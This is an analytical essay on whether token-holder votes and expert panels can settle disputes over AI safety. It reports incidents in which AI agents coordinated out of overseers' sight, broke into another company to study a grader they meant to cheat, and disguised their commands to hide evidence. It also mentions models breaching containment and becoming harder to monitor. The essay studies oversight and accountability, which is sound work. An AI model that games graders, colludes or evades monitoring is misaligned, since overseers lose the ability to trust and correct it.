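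Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, identify the same weakness in UMA, where the penalty for a missed vote depends on the voter's stake and not on how much work the question takes. They propose adjusting rewards to the work, and find that modest sums would be enough for nearly all disputed Polymarket bets. But they assume that checking an answer costs each voter between 20 cents and $4 on average, with $4 representing about 20 minutes of human work. A dispute over an AI system's ability to escape control would cost far more to check.

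### Voters are paid to agree

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a time or place might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. An answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using focal points to establish facts, in a scheme he called SchellingCoin. Every token holder votes in secret, and those who voted with the majority take money from those who didn't. Schuh gives the payoff to voter i as

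$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} +\delta h_i & \text{if } v_i = \mathrm{mode}(\mathbf{v}) \\ -\delta h_i & \text{if } v_i \neq \mathrm{mode}(\mathbf{v}) \end{cases}$$

where $h_i$ is her balance, $v_i$ is her vote, $\mathrm{mode}(\mathbf{v})$ is the winning answer and $\delta$ is the fraction of her balance that she gains or loses. The truth does not appear in the formula. If she thinks "yes" will win with probability m, voting yes has an expected payoff of $\delta h_i(2m-1)$, and voting no has the same payoff with the opposite sign. She should vote yes whenever m is above one half, whatever she believes about the question itself.

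Suppose a voter has 10,000 tokens and $\delta$ is 0.1%. She is 90% sure that no OpenAI agent broke into anything, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the other voters will say one did. On average, she gains 2 tokens by voting yes and loses 2 by voting no, which is what she believes.

The case for such a system is that the truth is usually the easiest thing to agree on. If a match ended 2–1, no voter has reason to expect the others to report another score. UMA says its questions can be "intersubjective", meaning that they may not be purely objective, but informed observers can check the answer and would widely agree on it. One of its examples is whether a blockchain project was hacked. By that standard, the question about OpenAI's agent would have been a bad one in mid-July 2026 but a good one in September, after outside investigators had published their findings.

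### "Is this model safe?"

A vote on whether an AI model is safe would be much less likely to settle on the truth. Suppose voters with 70% of the stake privately think a model is unsafe. Its developer has called it safe in a published report, and each voter expects the others to follow the report, if only because it is the one document they have all seen. Everyone votes "safe". Nobody loses any tokens, and the unanimous result makes the same answer more likely next time. If each voter had expected the others to follow a prominent critic, "unsafe" would have won just as easily. In both cases, no voter could have earned more by changing her vote alone.

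Legal wording would not necessarily lead voters to check the law themselves. After a California official said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, a voter could reasonably have expected other voters to repeat his answer, and would have had little reason to read the law's clause on deception.

One vague word can delay the settlement of a bet, even one about public events. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that an interim agreement had left the market in dispute because the bet's terms required "permanent" peace. People could agree on what such an agreement said and still disagree about whether it qualified. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their model because there is no clear sense in which a voter can be wrong about them, and so no basis for a penalty.

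Voters could answer a more specific question than "Is this model safe?", such as whether, according to a named investigator, the model accessed a computer outside its developer's network before a given date without being instructed to. But they would be judging whether an incident occurred, not whether the model is safe, and whoever wrote the question would already have decided which behavior matters and whose findings count.

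A question's creator can also influence the answer after betting has begun. Polymarket sometimes publishes clarifications during this period, which voters are supposed to consider, although these cannot change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 clarifications from question creators among about 185,000 questions. In an AI dispute, a clarification of what "safe" means could easily decide the case.

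Voters can avoid a yes or no by splitting a bet evenly between the two sides or by ruling that a proposed answer came too early. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of UMA's 3,323 recorded votes ended with "too early". That might be the most honest answer to many questions about AI risk. It works for a bet because payment can be delayed, but in a dispute over an AI model, someone would still have to decide whether the model stays in use in the meantime.

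### Drawing a jury by stake

Stake can also determine who votes instead of how much each vote counts. Accord, Schuh's arbitration system, draws its panels by stake and allows each account only one seat per panel. Kleros, an Ethereum service that has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, also draws jurors by stake, but one person can win several seats on a jury, each with its own vote. A rich attacker can get around Accord's limit by spreading tokens over many accounts, unless the court also checks credentials.

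Schuh works through a dispute between a client and a freelance developer over $2,000 held in escrow. Accord draws three jurors, who earn at least $5 each for voting with the final ruling and lose 200 units of their stake for voting against it. If neither side appeals within 72 hours, the case ends in about four days and costs $15 plus transaction fees.

Either side can appeal to a new panel with twice as many seats plus one, so panels grow from 3 to 7, 15 and finally 31. The last ruling determines the payments for every earlier panel. A juror loses money if she sided with a majority that a later panel overturned, and a lone dissenter collects all the fees from her panel if her answer wins in the end. Jurors on the first panel therefore have to predict how a larger panel would rule. That prediction may still be wrong, but one bribed colleague now has little effect on it.

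Larger panels also make it harder for an attacker to win by luck. If the attacker's accounts hold a share q of the stake, each seat goes to one of them with probability roughly q. Condorcet's formula gives the attacker's chance of winning a majority, with q in place of the judges' competence p. On a panel of three, an attacker with 25% of the stake has a chance of 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%.

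| Attacker's share of stake | 3 seats | 7 seats | 15 seats | 31 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |

An attacker with 25% of the stake has about a one in six chance of winning on the first panel and about a one in 770 chance on the last. If the attacker holds 60%, appeals make a win more likely.

UMA's direct vote involves no random selection, so a holder with 25% of the stake always has 25% of the votes and can't reach the threshold alone. That holder can still stall a ruling unless holders of at least 87% of the remaining stake vote for the same answer. Schuh notes that in March 2025 an actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market.

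Appeals are a safeguard only if the losing side uses them. In Schuh's example, the final appeal alone requires $315 up front, about half of it a refundable deposit. An attacker could also pay the loser to let the deadline pass. Whichever of the freelancer and the client loses at least knows it. In an AI dispute, the losing side might be a scattered public that nobody represents and that may not know it has lost, facing a developer that can afford every appeal.

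### What it costs to buy a ruling

UMA's penalties can't deter an attacker who expects to win, because only the losing side pays them. Voters who pass a false ruling with 65% of the stake collect the usual rewards. UMA says its "real security" is the value of its token. A false ruling would destroy confidence in the service, the token's price would collapse, and the attackers would have to wait a week before they could withdraw and sell their stake. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* concedes that the attackers could probably still sell their tokens for something.

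Liu and colleagues state a more exact condition. Let W be the value of the stake committed to a vote, α the fraction needed to control it, and π the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling. The vote is secure if

$$\alpha W \geq \pi$$

Whoever controls the vote must stand to lose at least as much as they could gain from a false ruling. With UMA's threshold of 65%, a possible gain of $1 million would require a total stake of about $1.54 million.

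Securing two disputes at once takes more stake than securing one. Suppose that $2 million of stake backs two votes, each offering a gain of $1 million. Either vote is secure by itself, but a group with 65% of the stake could falsify both, gaining $2 million while risking only $1.3 million. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how many disputes the same tokens can back.

The condition also assumes that somebody takes the attackers' stake after they have won. Liu and colleagues add a second-tier reviewer to do this, but UMA has none. Even ignoring that problem, they found that 24 of 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, less than 1%, had too much money bet on them for the available UMA stake to secure. The token was therefore probably valuable enough to secure most individual markets.

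An attacker might not need to buy tokens, though. In 2015 Buterin described a bribery scheme called the P + epsilon attack. Suppose a voter earns P for matching the winning answer and nothing otherwise, and the true answer is "yes". A briber makes a binding promise to pay slightly more than P to anyone who votes "no", but only if "yes" wins.

| | "Yes" wins | "No" wins |
|---|---|---|
| She votes yes | P | 0 |
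| She votes no | P + ε, from the briber | P, from the system |

Voting no pays better in both columns. If every voter reasons this way, "no" wins and the briber owes nothing.

The attack requires voters to trust the briber's promise and to care only about the payment for that vote. A blockchain program holding the money could guarantee the promise, and UMA's payments are so small that backing it would be cheap. If the attack failed and the true answer won with the minimum 65%, the briber would have to compensate the other 35% for their penalties and missed rewards, which would cost about $2,200 at the December price and the June stake.

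A falling token price would hurt voters far more than that, but it would hurt all holders equally, regardless of how they voted. The risk of a fall gives a large holder, whose vote might decide the result, a strong reason to refuse the bribe, but it gives a small holder almost none.

Schuh relies on appeals to make bribery expensive. If an attacker openly bribes Accord's jurors and faces an appeal every time, the attacker has to buy majorities of 2, 4, 8 and 16 seats, 30 in all. If each bribe is $205, enough to cover the $5 fee and a 200-unit penalty worth $200, the total is at least $6,150, about three times the amount in dispute. If the loser never appeals, the attacker needs to bribe only two jurors, which costs $410.

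### What an AI developer might gain

Suppose UMA's voters had to decide whether an AI model had crossed a safety threshold, and a ruling against the developer would take the model off the market. At 20.5 cents a token, the 19.8 million tokens staked in June 2026 would be worth about $4.1 million. There are several ways to estimate the price of controlling the vote.

| What the attacker would need | Tokens | Value at 20.5 cents |
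|---|---|---|
| 65% of the existing stake | 12.9 million | $2.6 million |
| 65% after adding new tokens to the existing stake | 36.8 million | $7.5 million |
| 65% of all tokens in circulation | 59.9 million | $12.3 million |

The middle row is the most realistic for an outsider, since UMA lets people add tokens until the secret voting period ends.

For the developer's side, Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November, or about $185 million a day. The rest of the example rests on invented assumptions:

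- The model brings in 10% of the company's revenue.
- The ruling would keep it off the market for 30 days.
- Half of the lost sales would go to the company's other models.
- The company would save 50 cents in costs for every dollar of revenue it lost.
- An honest vote would go against the company, and a false one would let it keep selling the model with no legal or other penalty.

The model would bring in about $554 million in thirty days of sales. Half of that would move to other models and costs would take up half of the rest, so a false ruling would be worth about $139 million. To meet the security condition, voters would need about $213 million at stake, roughly 50 times the value of all staked UMA and 11 times the market value of all UMA tokens in circulation.

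The assumptions could be far off without changing the result. If the gain were only a twentieth as large, it would still exceed the value of 65% of the existing stake. Buying 36.8 million tokens, or 40% of the circulating supply, would push up their price, but even at ten times the December price they would cost $75 million. The last assumption matters most. A large company caught buying a safety ruling could face lawsuits and lose customers, which might deter it more than anything in UMA's design. That deterrent would be weaker against an anonymous investor with a bet on the company's shares.

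A purpose-built system could require larger stakes. Each seat in Accord would need about $4.6 million at risk for bribing 30 of them to cost $139 million, and that requirement would exclude nearly everyone except investors and AI companies.

Even with a stake of $213 million, the security condition only compares what the attackers would lose with what they would gain. It leaves out the harm to everyone else. In the system that Liu and colleagues propose, a false ruling stands, and the attackers' stake compensates the people it harmed. That is a reasonable remedy for a lost bet, but if the false ruling had kept a dangerous AI model in use, the money might arrive after the harm was done.

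## What the record of stake-weighted votes shows

UMA's record is good on questions with obvious answers and much weaker on questions people argue about. Nearly all the evidence comes from Polymarket, where people bet on public events and can usually see within days whether a ruling was right.

### Routine questions

People rarely challenge a proposed answer. Nechepurenko reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records and found 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share at about 1.5%. Even fewer questions go to a vote, because a first challenge only resets the market. In *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) quotes Polymarket as saying that 0.21% of its markets had triggered a vote in the previous 12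 months.

When token holders did vote, they mostly ruled on timing. Of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 1,792 (54%) ended with "too early", 823 with yes, 640 with no and 68 with "unknown". Many proposals were premature because, according to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), Polymarket requested an answer for each market as soon as it was created, so people could propose one before the event had happened. The "too early" rulings corrected real mistakes, but these mistakes were easy to spot.

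A low challenge rate does not prove that the unchallenged answers were right. A wrong proposal can survive because nobody checked it within two hours, or because the people who doubted it were not sure enough to risk $750. Nechepurenko measured when people made and disputed proposals, not whether the accepted answers were true. Testing that would require checking a random sample of unchallenged answers against independent evidence.

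The low rate is still fairly reassuring for a football score, since many people with money on the match know how it ended. It would be much less reassuring for a question about an AI developer's internal logs, which nobody outside the company could check.

### Contested rulings

The clearest failure came in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The market had about $7 million in trading. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the answer, and UMA's voters upheld it after a challenge. Liu and colleagues use the case to show that public evidence cannot guarantee a correct ruling if the vote is insecure.

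The actor who, according to Schuh, changed the outcome had only about 25% of the vote, and winning required 65%. Holders of more than half of the remaining stake must have voted the same way as that actor, whether because they believed the answer, had bet on it, or expected it to win. UMA's payments don't depend on which of these reasons a voter had.

Other disputes had no such clear answer. In 2025 a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit attracted $242 million in trading, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The first proposed answer was "yes", but after nine days and several disputes the market settled as "no". This was consistent with UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. More than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, after the market should have settled.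 By then photographs of the clothes were public, so these traders were presumably betting on how UMA would rule.

Voters can also agree on every fact and still disagree about the ruling. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes a market on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. Some traders argued that the date of the sale decided the bet, but Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The market settled as "no", and traders sued Polymarket over the ruling in July. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) reports that a lawsuit that month alleged that Polymarket's way of settling bets could be manipulated.

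The same problem would come up often with AI incidents, because developers tend to discover and disclose them late. The Hugging Face break-in ended on July 13, 2026, but OpenAI connected it to its own test only days later. If a bet or contract had depended on whether an OpenAI agent would break into another company by July 15, voters would have had to decide whether to count an attack that nobody had yet traced to OpenAI.

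### Voters who follow a signal

A dispute from March 2026 shows how easily one announcement can move a vote. In a $12 million market, traders bet on whether President Donald Trump would talk to Chinese President Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it.

According to Devor, a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on March 29 on Discord, the chat service where UMA voters debate. There was no fresh news about a call, but the odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5%. Polymarket then declared that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two men had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market settled as "no".

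Some of those voters may have found Polymarket's reading of the rules convincing. But one would expect people who are paid to vote with the majority to vote the same way even if they were unconvinced, because each could infer from Polymarket's statement how the others were likely to vote.

Polymarket usually steps in earlier. In 83% of the cases that Nechepurenko could match to a request for an answer, it issued its clarification before anyone had proposed an answer. Polymarket can also leave a ruling in place and compensate the traders who lost. In one case, according to Devor, it refunded traders after saying that UMA "got this resolution wrong". A refund would not help people harmed by an unsafe AI system.

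Private lobbying is harder to see. In 2025, DL News reported on chat logs in which a token holder said prominent bettors often asked for votes that matched their bets. One person told the site that the trick was to post arguments just as voting began, so that opponents would reply too late.

### Who votes and what they have bet on

UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, but their votes are public, and so are bets on Polymarket. Outsiders can therefore measure how concentrated the voting is and look for voters who have bet on the result.

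*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, gives a snapshot of UMA's largest voters that appears to date from October 2025. Three news analyses followed in spring 2026. Devor's analysis appeared in Barron's on May 12. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, and Chepkova (2026) summarizes its figures in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Bloomberg published an analysis by Emily Nicolle and Demetrios Pogkas at about the same time, which the news aggregator Feedbagel summarizes.

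| Analysis | Evidence | Concentration | Voters with bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Snapshot of voting wallets | Top five wallets had 45.6% of votes; top 13 had over 65% | — |
| Osipovich and Kessler, Wall Street Journal | Blockchain data on disputes | Ten largest wallets had over half the votes in most disputes | At least one in about a fifth of disputes |
| Devor, Barron's | Random sample of 50 votes over four months | — | At least one in 36 of the 50 |
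| Nicolle and Pogkas, Bloomberg | Polymarket's most contested bets | Nine wallets had effective control | — |

The figures on concentration agree fairly well. If Rahman and colleagues measured shares of all staked tokens, the 13 largest wallets together held enough votes to pass any ruling. The true concentration could be higher, because one person can own several wallets, or lower, because several people can pool their tokens in one.

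The figures on conflicts of interest look much further apart. The Journal found a voter with a bet in about 20% of disputes, while the figure in Barron's sample was 72%. Chance does not explain the gap, since 36 such votes in a random sample of 50 suggest a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%.

The period covered doesn't explain the gap either. According to Market Briefs, a financial newsletter, the Journal found more than 300 disputes in which voters had open bets. Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputes between January and the middle of May 2026. At the rate Barron's found, those months alone would have produced about 800 such cases. Disputes that never reached a vote probably don't explain the Journal's low figure, because its count works out at about 250 disputes a month, and Devor counted 354 votes in March alone.

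The two analyses most likely differ because they linked voters to bettors in different ways. Someone can vote from one wallet and bet from another, and a strict test for connecting the two will miss many conflicts. The Journal found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. The analyses may also have differed on how large a bet had to be, or when the voter had to hold it. Barron's used an AI coding tool to search the blockchain data, so its analysis may include some false matches. Still, one dispute in five is probably a lower bound.

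In every case that Barron's found, the voters with bets voted for the answer that would pay them. But an honest person who has studied a question will also usually bet on the answer she believes and then vote for it. The pattern shows that voters had a reason to be biased, but not how many would have voted differently without a bet.

One prominent voter, known as Scout, defended the practice on those grounds, telling the Journal that the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, had removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. The argument has some force because bettors have a reason to learn the facts and the rules, but they also have a reason to ignore anything that would cost them money.

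The same choice would be worse in AI, because so many of the field's experts work for developers. Reporters could find conflicts of interest among UMA's voters because the bets and the votes were both on public blockchains, but a voter's salary, shares or consulting contract would not be recorded there.

### How UMA and Polymarket replied

Polymarket told Barron's that slashing gives voters "strong financial disincentives" to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. The sums are too small to support this. Even at 51 cents a token, the price Devor reported in May 2026, a voter with 10% of the stake would have lost at most about $1,600 by ending up on the losing side, including the missed reward. Anyone with more money than that depending on a bet would have been better off voting for the side they had bet on, if the vote decided the result.

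A large voter would lose far more if the token's price collapsed, and UMA relies mainly on that threat. It may well deter blatant fraud, but it is weak in a dispute over what counts as a suit, where a self-interested vote looks much like an honest one.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said that the conflicted votes Barron's found "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". One could test this by recounting without those votes. But a large voter can also affect the result by persuading others to follow, as the Trump–Xi dispute suggests, and a recount would not detect that influence.

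Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and said improvements are coming, according to Chepkova. Polymarket's newer US platform does not use UMA. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, has always settled its own markets, which avoids anonymous voters but makes the company the judge of its customers' disputes.

### Limits on who may propose

The main reform so far restricts who can propose answers, not who can vote on them. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed in July that UMA approve a new version of its contract for Polymarket to manage. UMA's token holders passed the proposal on August 6, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, and the restrictions on proposers took effect on September 5.

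Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* gives the figures behind the change. The first list had 40 addresses. Some belonged to Polymarket or Risk Labs, which jointly managed the list, and the others had each made at least 20 proposals in three months with more than 95% accuracy. Together the 40 had made 96% of recent proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else.

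Based on these numbers, the remaining 4% of proposals contained about two-thirds of all the errors. If the approved proposers had made those proposals too, with their usual accuracy, errors would have fallen by about 65%. UMA reported a fall of 59% in the first month. Comparing one month with another is weak evidence by itself, but this result is close to what we would expect from the earlier records. "Accuracy" presumably means agreement with the final ruling, so a wrong answer that nobody challenged would count as correct.

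UMA then relaxed the requirements so that proposals would arrive faster. UMA's *Default proposer whitelist* now requires five proposals in six months, still with more than 95% accuracy. People can build that record on markets that do not use the whitelist.

Weighting judges by their past accuracy works well here because there are thousands of similar questions with quick answers. But UMA's criteria do not depend on the subject, so someone could earn a place on the list with five football scores and then propose an answer about an AI company. UMA gives "Which company has the best AI model by the end of August?" as an example of a more complex question. A good record on simple questions is weak evidence that a person can answer that one.

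The reform left the vote with UMA's token holders. The conflicts that the Journal and Barron's found came to light eight months after the restrictions began. Disputes also kept increasing as more people used Polymarket. By mid-May 2026, Polymarket had had more disputes that year than in all of 2025.

### Turnout and concentration in token-governed organizations

Many online organizations use token votes to decide how to spend money or change their software. Turnout varies enormously. It is about 5% of tokens on four platforms and about 64% of voting power in organizations that use the Service Nervous System (SNS), a governance system on the Internet Computer blockchain.

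Part of the gap comes from the design. SNS members have to lock up tokens before they can vote, and they get more voting power for a longer lock. They earn rewards for voting, and they can set their votes to copy another member's automatically, so someone who has never read a proposal may still count as taking part.

The two published turnout figures also have different denominators. Suppose an organization has 1,000 tokens, members have locked 100 of them on equal terms, and the owners of 64 of those locked tokens vote. Turnout is 64% of voting power but 6.4% of tokens. So the two figures could come from organizations whose members are about equally active. Neither measures how many people voted, or how many of them studied the question.

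Low participation also makes large holders more powerful. A 2026 study of 48 token-governed organizations examined how power is concentrated by staking and by delegation, in which holders give their votes to someone else. In UMA, a holder who staked 5% of the circulating tokens in June 2026 would have had about 23% of the votes, because only about 22% of circulating tokens were staked. Delegation can concentrate power further if many small holders choose the same delegate.

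Delegation could improve decisions if people chose delegates who knew more than they did. But it also makes the result depend on fewer independent judgments, and anyone trying to capture the vote has fewer people to win over. In an AI dispute, high turnout would not be very reassuring if a handful of delegates had cast most of the votes and nobody knew who paid them.

### From public events to AI safety

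The best evidence for UMA comes from questions that many people could answer soon after the event. After a first challenge, a new proposal typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes, depending on which version of the system Polymarket was using. That is long enough to look up a score or a court decision, but investigators needed weeks to establish what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face.

UMA's record is therefore most relevant to narrow judgments about incidents, made after the evidence is public, such as whether a published investigation found that an agent had entered another company's servers. Even then, the Strategy dispute suggests that whoever writes the question would need to specify whether the date of the event or the date of its disclosure counts.

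The record is much less informative about safety judgments. People could recognize the Ukraine ruling as a mistake because no agreement existed. If token holders wrongly ruled that an AI model had a low risk of escaping its developer's control, the model might run for years without escaping, and the ruling would look correct. Even an escape would not by itself prove the ruling wrong, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

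## How expert panels are chosen and what they may decide

Anyone who buys UMA's token can vote on its disputes, whereas the members of an expert panel are selected. A panel's rulings depend partly on who selects its members and how much evidence those members are allowed to see.

Three examples from 2026 differ in how experts are chosen and what they may decide. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to advise the office that enforces the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic each invited METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, to examine their models or their claims about risk. Researchers at Oxford proposed a confidential panel to check safety claims in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. None of these groups could order a developer to withdraw a model.

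### Choices in designing a panel

Whoever appoints a panel can influence its rulings by picking members whose views are already known or by deciding which question they answer. That power may belong to a regulator, an outside body such as a conference, or the developer under review.

The appointer also has to decide what counts as expertise. Appointers have no record of predictions about AI catastrophes to go by, so they rely on credentials such as research posts and experience in testing models, which are a weaker guide in a young field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Experts on such a panel have to rely heavily on judgment, which is hard for others to assess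 unless the experts explain it.

Rules on conflicts of interest can exclude people with ties to developers from panels, keep them off particular cases, or require them to disclose the ties. Strict rules protect a panel's independence but leave fewer eligible people who understand the most advanced systems.

The voting rule can matter as much as the membership. Suppose seven experts review a developer's claim that its model is safe, and each independently has an 80% chance of judging the claim correctly. A majority would be right 97% of the time. If objecting required a unanimous vote, the panel would catch 21% of unsound claims, and if one member's vote were enough, it would object to 79% of sound ones.

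Publishing the vote helps readers judge how much to trust the result. If sound and unsound claims start out equally likely, a 4–3 vote by these experts gives odds of 4 to 1 that the majority is right, the same as one expert's opinion. A 7–0 vote gives odds of more than 16,000 to 1, though that is far too high for any real panel whose members share evidence. A consensus statement can look the same in both cases, which is a good reason to let dissenters publish their own views.

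A panel's ruling may bind the parties, trigger action by a regulator, or have no legal effect. In the last case, a developer may still follow the ruling but is not required to.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission invited applications for its scientific panel from June 16 to September 14, 2025, and established the panel on June 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) describes a body that advises and supports the EU's AI Office and national authorities, particularly on enforcing the AI Act.

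Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems. Most work in universities, and the rest for public-sector, independent research or civil society organizations. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. The European Commission took at most three people from any one country, and when candidates were equally qualified it preferred the underrepresented gender. Members sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The members nominated their chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

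The panel's strongest formal tool is the *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a category that brings stricter duties for its developer. The panel has to describe the relevant facts and its reasons, but it does not need proof.

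The act leaves the procedure for issuing an alert to Implementing Regulation 2025/454. There is a good argument for requiring only a modest share of the votes to issue one, because an unnecessary alert might take the AI Office and a developer some weeks of work, while a missed one could leave a dangerous model in use.

Article 90 allows but does not require the AI Office to use its investigative powers after an alert. The Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using these powers, and must also tell the Board about any measures it takes. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Office has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover for non-compliance. The 36-person team is the Office's evaluation unit,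 which has to cover all the leading developers.

The public record shows no alert from the panel so far, though a confidential one is possible. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the November 23 meeting, mentions no alert.

The panel has had some influence on the AI Office's inquiries. On October 9 the Commission called a special meeting about models escaping control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself. Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what each company had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a news report summarized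 by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Asking about *every* instance made sense because developers had found several earlier breakouts only after searching their old records. But the answers come from the companies. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories included the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argued that the act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. Panel members can help the AI Office notice an evasive answer, but they can't tell from the answer alone whether a company has left out an incident.

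In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects, so it has no record yet by which to judge its accuracy.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR reached the evidence on the Hugging Face break-in much faster than any regulator. Its team began work at OpenAI's offices on July 29, sixteen days after the attack ended and four days before the AI Office gained its powers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26.

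OpenAI had asked for the investigation and set its terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days on site. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after their first report raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, and again after their second report pointed out gaps. They eventually had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

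The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected an automated grader to read their logs and disqualify them for cheating.

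METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers, which is the usual explanation. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check the agents expected, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

The agents had also tampered with part of the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some of its commands as other commands, though only on a small scale. The three people could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". They also knew that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

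Readers of the published report could check very little of this. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures. Readers could see how METR had classified the agents' messages, but without the transcripts they could not repeat the analysis to check whether 700 was correct.

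METR secured the right to describe the terms of the investigation and to disclose whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two could not agree on how to describe. It reported no important redactions other than the exceptions noted in the text. This disclosure is useful, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment of what counts as important.

OpenAI excluded some of the most important topics from the investigation, including the earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans to prevent another attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover more, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months. In August, its investigators could explain in detail what the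 agents did during one week in July, but could not say whether OpenAI had made another attack less likely.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models to run its analysis. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They acknowledged that this had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. This is good evidence that depending on future invitations can influence what even a careful reviewer publishes.

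### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewing a company's argument is different from investigating an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made several claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report claimed, among other things, that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

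Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

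The two conclusions are compatible. A weak model with bad goals may be unable to do much damage, so an assessor can believe that the risk is low without believing that the goals are good. However, this reassurance stops applying as models improve. METR's agreement with Anthropic is only a small part of what the review offers.

METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence described there, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence accurately. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review.

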